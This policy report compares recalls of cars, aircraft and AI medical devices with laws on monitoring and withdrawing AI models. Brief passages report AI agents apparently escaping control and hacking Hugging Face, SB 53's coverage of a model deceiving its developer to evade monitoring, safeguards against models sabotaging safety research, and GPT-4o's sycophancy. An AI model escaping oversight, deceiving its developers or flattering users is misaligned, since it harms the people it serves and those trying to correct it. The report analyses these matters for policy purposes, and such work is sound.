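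Many owners of recalled cars never get them repaired. In recalls from 2010 to 2022, major makers had fixed 61 per cent of the vehicles by the fifth quarterly report. The rate was about 80 per cent when the remedy was available within 60 days and about 50 per cent when it took a year. Owners of older cars were less likely to get the repair, partly because they visit dealers less often. NHTSA can't verify the makers' figures.

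Software fixes sent over the air reach a larger share of recalled cars. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* covers recalls that reached their eighth quarterly report in 2025. Tesla's five largest, which it fixed over the air, covered about 1.9 million cars in total, and each reached between 96.5 and 99.7 per cent of its cars. Tesla's seven smaller recalls, most of which needed a physical repair, each reached between 69 and 89 per cent. NHTSA warns against comparing recalls because parts shortages affect some of them, but avoiding such shortages is one of the main advantages of a software fix.

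A hosted AI model is even easier to correct, while one whose weights people have downloaded is harder to correct than an old car, because nobody keeps a register of the copies. But these rates measure only how many cars received a remedy, not whether it worked, and ineffective remedies have been the main problem with driving software.

### What Cruise didn't tell regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but ran over her. It then tried to pull over and dragged her 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour, Bloomberg News reported.

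Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and didn't mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from NHTSA and received the full video on 13 October. Vice reported that Cruise denied withholding it. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems. It also found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting, and that nobody there told the officials.

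The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident. The suspension took effect immediately and had no end date (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise soon stopped driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to NHTSA, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

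Cruise detected the problem within hours, so its monitoring worked. The delay came from what the company told the DMV, which could act only because another agency had better information. An AI developer similarly holds nearly all the evidence about its model. A duty to report is much stronger if it covers the original records and more than one outside body receives them. The DMV gave misrepresentation as a separate ground for suspension, so a company could lose its permit for misleading officials even if it could defend the safety of its cars.

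### Tesla's Autopilot recall

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in August 2021, after Teslas using it had hit parked emergency vehicles. The agency was concerned that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. In December 2023, 28 months after the investigation began, Tesla agreed to recall about two million cars, though it disagreed with the agency's analysis. It sent out a software update with more warnings and checks, and drivers could keep using Autopilot during the investigation and the recall.

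In April 2024 NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation after linking foreseeable misuse of the system to at least 13 fatal crashes. On the same day it opened a recall query to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Cars with the new software had continued to crash, and the agency's early tests of them had raised concerns. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

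NHTSA also found that Tesla didn't know about every Autopilot crash. Tesla's cars mostly sent crash data when an airbag or similar device had deployed, which happens in only about 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. A maker with millions of connected cars could therefore miss most of the relevant failures.

Tesla's remedy reduced the risk only if drivers responded to it. AI developers have the same problem when they add a warning to a model instead of restricting what it can do.

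### Waymo's recalls up to late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Its recalls are the closest precedent for withdrawing a hosted AI model because Waymo owns every affected car, knows which software each one runs, and can restrict them all remotely. The table lists four of these recalls, with dates from Waymo's filings and press reports.

| Fault | Who noticed | Who decided | Time to a restriction or fix | Did use stop? |
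|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, 2025 | Waymo's monitoring | Waymo | 56 days from the first known incident until every car had the fix | No |
| Driving into flood water, April 2026 | Waymo | Waymo | Same day | Only where and when flooding was likely |
| Entering freeway construction zones, May 2026 | Waymo | Waymo | One day after seven cars entered closed lanes | Yes, on freeways, for about five weeks |
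| Entering closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Waymo and California officials | The DMV in California, Waymo elsewhere | About six weeks after the first of 11 incidents | Yes, on freeways |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school bus fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while children might be crossing. Waymo found the first known case on 22 September and sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November. It decided to declare a recall only on 2 December, after every car had received the fix. Returning to the earlier release might have removed the fault sooner, but Waymo wrote a correction instead.

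The cars kept running near schools in the meantime. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo was asked to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure its cars would obey the law. Waymo didn't agree. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents with school buses in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after the fix.

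In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had counted happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

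The fix may still have helped, despite that majority. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the two months before it and 30 in the ten months afterwards. Most incidents would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to 3. Waymo's fleet was also growing, which could add incidents even if each car caused fewer. But a lower rate isn't enough when the cars are still passing stopped school buses. Citations are also a poor measure because police don't see every violation.

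According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car drove onto a flooded road on 20 April, and the company restricted driving at risky times and places the same day. Waymo had no permanent fix when it filed the recall, and NHTSA told it to amend the report once it could describe one. A restriction like this protects people before anyone knows how to repair the fault.

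Waymo's freeway incidents show the danger of letting a company decide when its cars are ready to return to freeways. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that six of its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made improvements, but on 18 May seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began new software updates on 16 June. It began resuming freeway trips on 25 June, four days before it finished the updates.

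Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars had another 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes, none involving a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Another driver filmed one car trying to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a freeway (Paoletto, 2026, in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway trips in its other markets. It then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, again without a permanent fix. On the same day, it filed a separate recall because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault it had already corrected.

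In June, Waymo itself decided that its cars were ready to return to freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that this time the DMV's restriction stays until Waymo shows the department that its corrections work. Delay now costs the company money, as it does in a trial release with a fixed end date. An AI developer could accept the same rule by letting an outside body decide when to lift a restriction.

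The DMV left Waymo's other services running. If Waymo is even roughly right that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, stopping the whole service would probably have put some passengers in more dangerous cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that allow permit restrictions as well as suspensions, which should make it easier to act early.

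Waymo's number of recalls is weak evidence of how safe it is. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted the construction-zone recall as the company's sixth. A company could have many recalls because it is careless or because it looks hard for faults and reports them. Two of the faults apparently came back after a fix, which is more informative than the count.

A failed fix can do as much harm as a broken promise, because the defective product stays in use. In the worked example, when users lose little from a withdrawal, early release is justified only if the developer keeps its promise with a probability of at least about 0.58. If a developer relies on fixes instead of withdrawals, acts on 80 per cent of defects, and its fixes work 70 per cent of the time, it stops the harm in 56 per cent of cases, just below that threshold.

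### The 132 days between two 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

The same aircraft had developed the same fault the day before. Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that the earlier crew had regained control by switching off the motor that adjusts the tail. But the crew's written report left out important details, including that step, and the aircraft flew again the next morning. The first warning came before anyone died, but it didn't reach the people who could have grounded the aircraft.

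Boeing soon knew what MCAS had done. On 7 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the fault. Boeing began rewriting the software and expected to finish within months. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime.

In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody corrected the software, according to the House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020). The agency reached that figure even while assuming that nearly all crews would respond correctly.

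The same estimate could make a short wait look safe. It covered a future fleet of about 4,800 aircraft, so if each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean about one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. Roughly 350 aircraft were then in service, so the chance of a crash in the next 19 weeks would be a little over 1 per cent. This is a rough reconstruction, not the FAA's calculation, but it shows how a regulator could consider a defect unacceptable in the long run and still let the aircraft fly until the fix arrived.

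On 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. Its crew had switched off the tail motor but couldn't move the tail by hand at that speed. The instructions to pilots, which were supposed to make the delay safe, had relied on them doing something very difficult in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's tests of how pilots would respond to MCAS hadn't simulated all the alarms a failed sensor could set off.

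China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis to do the same, but it did so on 13 March, after new evidence linked the two crashes. It allowed flights again only in November 2020. Boeing had expected to finish the software fix within months, but the fix was part of a much broader review and was not in passenger service until two years after the first crash.

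In December 2018, the FAA had the authority and the records, and a fix was in progress. But no rule required it to ground an aircraft when its own risk estimate passed a certain level, so it could keep deciding that a little more time was acceptable. An AI developer that knows about a defect and is working on a fix will face the same temptation. If it keeps the model available in the meantime, it should set a date for taking the model offline if the fix isn't ready, and test any interim safeguard under realistic conditions.

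### Recalls of AI medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 per cent, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

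Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, which is evidence from patients that a device works. Companies can often avoid new patient studies because the main route to market, 510(k), requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lee and colleagues suggest that this may let through faults that a clinical study would have found.

Missing studies could plausibly have caused the recalls, but the link between them isn't proof. Publicly traded companies made about 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. These companies may sell more units, so faults are found sooner, or they may face more pressure from investors to launch early. Many of the devices were also too new to have had a late recall, which partly explains the share of recalls that came in the first year.

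A low recall rate isn't reassuring by itself either. If a program misses a tumour on a scan, the doctor may miss it too, and perhaps nobody will connect the later diagnosis with the software. US rules require makers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, generally within 30 days of learning of them, but this works only if somebody connects the harm with the device.

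### Approving changes in advance

Makers of AI devices want to keep improving them after approval. Requiring a full application for every significant update would be slow, but letting makers update freely could make an approved device worse. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA authorise predetermined change control plans, in the same law that reformed accelerated drug approval. The maker describes future changes when it applies and, once the FDA authorises the plan, can make them without a new application.

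The FDA's guidance from December 2024 asks for three things:

1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for making it, including the data, the retraining, the tests the new version has to pass and how the update will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the changes might affect one another.

Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding on brain scans and wants to extend it to a new brand of scanner. Its plan could require the updated version to find at least 95 per cent of bleeds in 1,000 scans from the new machines, and to do no worse than before on scans from the old ones. The company can release the update under the plan only if it passes, but can then do so immediately. Using the software to find tumours would need a new application because that is a new purpose.

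This approach sets the standard before the company has spent money on an update and wants to release it. An AI developer could use the same method for routine updates and save its longest tests for larger changes. But a plan covers only the problems its writers anticipated. OpenAI's required tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, and Waymo's change to its prediction software affected how cars behaved around school buses. A plan should also require the developer to run a broad set of tests on behaviour that the update isn't supposed to change, and to keep the previous version ready for a rollback.

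### What the working cases share

Restrictions protected people fastest when someone could stop use without first proving every detail of the fault. California's DMV did this with Cruise and with Waymo's freeway trips, and aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX within three days of its second crash. NHTSA could also have sought an order against Tesla, but it investigated for more than two years while people continued to use Autopilot.

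The authority also has to know where the product is. Airlines and regulators can identify every aircraft, and Waymo can identify each of its cars and the software it runs. Ordinary car makers have to contact owners by post, and often fail to reach them. For an AI model, the authority would need a current list of every company that hosts it and every business product that runs on it.

A duty to report lets the authority act on evidence that it couldn't collect itself. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school, leaving the child with minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and sent the legally required report five days later. Because it had to report the collision anyway, Waymo had little to gain by staying silent.

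The 737 MAX had all three of these protections after its first crash. Regulators could ground it, knew where every aircraft was and had a report of the fault, but they still waited. A monitoring promise therefore also needs a trigger that requires the people who can stop a product to do so.

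## What the law can enforce

Regulators can order a faulty car or aircraft out of use, but most AI laws give nobody that power over a model. The table compares three laws governing developers of the most capable models, as they stand in December 2026. Only the European Union's law lets an authority demand a model's withdrawal.

| Question | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
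| Is it in force? | Yes, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Not until 1 January 2027 |
| Must the developer monitor a released model? | Yes, for serious risks and incidents | Only as its own published framework provides | Only as its own published framework provides |
| How fast must it report? | Without undue delay, or 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
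| Can an authority demand withdrawal? | Yes | No | No |
| Largest penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Illinois has passed a similar law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the think tank AEI. The United States has no federal law of this kind, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

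### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU. It presumes this risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train the model. Developers must test such models, assess and reduce the risks from their use, and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

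The Commission's Code of Practice, from July 2025, adds detail to the Act's requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They agree to monitor their models after release and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risk stops being acceptable. This comes closer to a trigger than anything in the American laws, although each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

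Once a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident, the Code gives it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health or property. If a five-day deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 17 August, 24 days before it emailed the Australian government. But the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, which couldn't have repaired the Australian website.

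The European Commission's *Article 91* and *Article 92* pages describe its powers to demand documents and have independent experts test a model, with access to the source code if necessary. Its *Article 93* page lists what it can then request, including measures to reduce a risk and the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request, according to its *Article 101* page.

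The process could be slow. The Commission may begin with a "structured dialogue", and before imposing a fine it must share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear the developer's response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Neither article sets a deadline for these steps. No request to withdraw a model seems to have become public in the first four months after these powers took effect.

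Article 93 also lets the Commission make a monitoring promise legally binding if the developer offers it during the dialogue as a way to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then close the case. A developer could, for example, offer to switch off a model's web browsing if a specified type of failure exceeded a set rate. Article 101 doesn't list breach of such a commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to treat it as a breach of the Act or request the measure again.

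Amendments dated 27 July 2026 delayed other parts of the Act (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems in fields such as employment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force. But the postponed rules include a duty to monitor high-risk systems after sale, so a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model doesn't yet have to check it for small, hidden biases that only large samples reveal.

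### California's SB 53

California lets developers write their own safety promises but requires them to keep the ones they publish. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer of such a model with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. If it doesn't follow the framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty.

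SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer identifies and responds to serious incidents, but the framework doesn't have to promise a withdrawal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company names as its SB 53 framework, commits it to investigate incidents and "if necessary" to mitigate and contain them. A court would struggle to find a breach of that commitment. A rival that promised to withdraw its model within a day of a specified finding would take on much more legal risk, so SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

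A developer can also change its framework after releasing a model, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore enforces the current version of the promise, which may be weaker than the one that helped win acceptance for the release.

The reporting duty is narrow too. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The duty also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, lawmakers narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

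As a result, the law didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). However, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's head of global affairs, lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI has supported. Lehane also wants developers to have to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models bypass during development or testing. Such notice would have helped the Australian government more than a report to California's emergency services office, where incident reports go under SB 53.

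### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

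OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for this kind of autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

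The ambiguity may help OpenAI less than it seems. SB 53 excuses a false statement about safety if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such excuse for failing to follow a framework. However, SB 53 also has no rule for interpreting an unclear framework against the developer that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, no SB 53 lawsuit or penalty over the model had become public, so nobody knows how a court would interpret the law.

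The Midas Project has since made further accusations. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, OpenAI set out a scale from one to three for rating each model on four kinds of risk, including loss of human control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI published no such ratings for GPT-5.6, its earlier preview version or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed them under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

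Having two frameworks may also put some of OpenAI's promises outside SB 53. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that go beyond its legal duties. If only the *Frontier Governance Framework* counts under SB 53, California can't penalise OpenAI just for breaking a stricter promise in the *Preparedness Framework*. The state would have to show that OpenAI had made a false or misleading statement.

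### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law copies much of California's, including making developers liable if they don't follow their own frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original law in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm DWT's analysis, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so the developer can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. But the law defines incidents almost exactly as California does. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it probably wouldn't have triggered the deadline in either state.

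New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement of their ownership and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which makes this weaker than a licence requirement. The more important difference from California is that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. The office could use them to require more information about incidents, but it is not clear that it could use them to order a developer to withdraw a model.

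The bill that lawmakers passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law doesn't. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* gives the original penalties as up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final figures.

The federal government may also challenge both state laws. DWT notes that an executive order by President Trump directs agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

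### When breaking a promise counts as deception

Older laws can make a voluntary promise binding even if no AI law does. US consumer law doesn't require companies to promise much, but it punishes them for misleading people. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has no special power over AI, settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app company. Everalbum had told users that it wouldn't apply facial recognition without their agreement and would delete their photos if they closed their accounts. The FTC alleged that it had broken both promises, and the settlement required it to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos.

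In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, of unfairly applying a looser privacy policy to information it had collected under a stricter one. By the same reasoning, a developer might act unfairly if it loosened its withdrawal terms for a model it had already released, because people may have relied on the original terms. No regulator seems to have tried this argument.

California is now testing whether a false claim about monitoring is deceptive. After the break-in at Hugging Face, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves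 Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 15 November (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and wants a court order as well as penalties. A court could therefore restrict how OpenAI works, a remedy SB 53 doesn't provide.

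No court has ruled on these allegations. They concern models that OpenAI was testing, so the case may not decide when a developer has to withdraw a public model. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit is closer to that question. It accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of launching ChatGPT deceptively while disregarding safety warnings, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

Penalties under general consumer law can greatly exceed those under SB 53. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. In 2022, a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

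A developer can also make its promise directly to an authority that can enforce it. In October 2025 OpenAI needed state approval to restructure, and *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) mentions concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". A state can more easily hold a company to such an agreement than to a blog post, but a promise to prioritise safety doesn't specify when a model has to be withdrawn.

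### Promises to investors, customers and the public

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so investors can now sue it over important false statements about how it monitors its models. If the statement is in the offering documents, they do not have to prove that Anthropic meant to mislead them. For later statements, they generally have to prove that it knew the truth or was reckless.

The most relevant precedent is Boeing's 2022 settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after the first crash. The charges concerned Boeing's statements to investors, not its failure to ground the aircraft. Securities law similarly gives a developer a reason to be honest about a defective model but doesn't require it to withdraw the model. A company can also protect itself by warning investors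 that it may change its safety policy at any time. No court seems to have held an AI developer liable to investors for breaking a monitoring promise.

Contract law helps people who have a specific promise from the developer. A business customer can negotiate a right to prompt warnings, for example, but a member of the public usually can't enforce a policy on a company's website. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a Yahoo employee had told Cecilia Barnes that the company would take down fake profiles of her that her former boyfriend had posted, but the profiles stayed up for about two months. A US appeals court let Barnes sue over that promise, but added that a general monitoring policy would not have been enough.

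Product liability applies whether or not the developer made a promise. An EU directive that treats software as a product applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, people can claim compensation for injury or damaged property without proving that the maker was careless, though they normally still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The maker may also be liable for defects that arise after sale if it still controls the product through updates, as the developer of a hosted model does. This gives developers a good reason to fix or withdraw a dangerous model.

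American law is less settled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling on whether its chatbot was defective.

US courts are also cautious about holding sellers liable for failing to recall a product. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a seller is liable only if the government ordered a recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. Some states, including California, may also hold a seller liable if a reasonable seller would have recalled the product. No court seems to have issued a judgment applying either rule to an AI model.

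### How the penalties compare with revenue

SB 53's penalties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year. The maximum penalty of $1 million is about 17 hours' revenue for the smallest of them. OpenAI reportedly earned about $13 billion in 2025, so it would earn that amount in about 40 minutes and New York's $3 million penalty in about two hours. The EU's maximum is about 11 days' revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, that would be about $390 million.

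The penalty would be larger for several violations, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them. If each of the three releases in the Midas Project's September complaint counted as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million. If each release's four missing ratings counted separately, it would be $12 million, which is still less than half a day's revenue for OpenAI.

These sums are too small to change the decision of the hypothetical developer that saved $80 million by leaving a defective model available. With a 30 per cent chance of exposure, an extra $1 million fine would raise its expected cost by only $300,000. The extra fine would have to be about $267 million to cancel the saving, and the EU could impose that only on a company with annual turnover of at least $8.9 billion.

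### Whether small fines matter

Supporters of SB 53 mostly defend it for other reasons. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents it as a way to gather evidence about AI's risks. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also describes an approach that starts with transparency and builds the evidence for later rules without halting AI development.

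Disclosure can lead a developer to withdraw a model even if the fine is negligible. The hypothetical developer would withdraw its model once the chance of exposure passed 39 per cent, so a law that raised that chance from 30 to 40 per cent would achieve more than a fine of $200 million. The Midas Project's complaints give this argument some support. The watchdog could spot the missing ratings because OpenAI had to publish its framework.

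But SB 53 exempts incident reports, which contain the most damaging information, from California's open records law. The state will publish only an annual summary that leaves out company names. Customers won't be able to tell from the summary which model to avoid, so an incident will hurt a developer's reputation only if news of it gets out another way.

The opposing view is that a law must be able to stop sales, because a model keeps doing harm while lawyers argue about fines. California sued OpenAI 127 days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. In the worked example on early release, a defective model would do about 1,800 units of harm in that time. Sarepta, by contrast, stopped shipping its gene therapy after three days because it needed the FDA's goodwill.

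A public order to withdraw a model can also work without a large fine, because it reveals the defect and the developer can't refuse it quietly. For the invented developer, liability and lost reputation would then cost $700 million, twice the cost of withdrawing the model. Once an authority knows about a defect, an order is therefore more useful than a heavier fine. Until then, an order achieves nothing, and the authority depends on disclosure.

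Governments without such a power have used laws meant for other purposes. Italy blocked ChatGPT under privacy law in 2023, and US export controls led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026. Both measures worked quickly, but a privacy regulator can't act on dangerous medical advice unless it also finds a privacy problem.

### When a duty to withdraw could backfire

If every report of serious harm led automatically to withdrawal, staff with an uncertain finding would have a reason to call it minor or stop investigating. Current penalties would do little to prevent this. The hypothetical developer would lose $350 million by withdrawing its model, while the penalty in New York for a first failure to report an incident is at most $1 million. Figueroa and colleagues' model points to a similar problem with looking for harm before release.

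Aviation rules encourage honest reports by protecting the people who make them. Pilots and others can report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and if they do so within ten days, the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. SB 53's confidentiality may similarly encourage reporting, though it would also reduce the public pressure that the law's supporters hope for.

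A company may hesitate to withdraw a product if victims can use the withdrawal against it in court. US federal courts generally don't let victims use a later safety measure to prove that a product was defective. The EU's new directive lets courts take a recall into account, although a recall doesn't prove a defect by itself. European developers may therefore have slightly more reason to delay a withdrawal.

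Strict rules can also keep useful products off the market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU a model that could handle images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The dispute was mainly about the use of personal data, so it is weak evidence about the effects of withdrawal duties. But it shows that a developer may skip a market when it can't predict what regulators will demand.

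A law could reduce both problems by requiring a temporary restriction first. The developer would have to report a suspected defect within days and switch off the affected feature, while the rest of the model stayed available. It would have to withdraw the model only if the defect proved serious and the developer couldn't contain the harm. After a false alarm, the developer would have lost one feature for a few days, and the fine for hiding a defect could be much larger than that loss.

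## Outside checks and penalties a developer accepts in advance

Few laws can force a developer to withdraw a model, so a developer that wants the public to rely on its monitoring promise has to offer more than the promise itself. It can let outsiders check whether it is keeping the promise and agree in advance to a substantial penalty if it isn't.

### How companies kept earlier promises

Sixteen AI companies signed the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments, which include testing models, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question on which they found enough evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent,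 and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent overall but only 17 per cent for protecting weights, where 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure public evidence of compliance, which can differ from actual compliance. A company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret would score zero for that commitment, and one that describes a good practice but carries it out badly could score full marks. The companies had agreed to publish such evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. Apple had also signed only five months before the study's cut-off.

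The study is better evidence about how the White House designed the commitments. Many were vague, and nobody had the job of checking them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show success, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months. None of the 30 questions concerned withdrawing a released model, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence about a promise to monitor and withdraw one.

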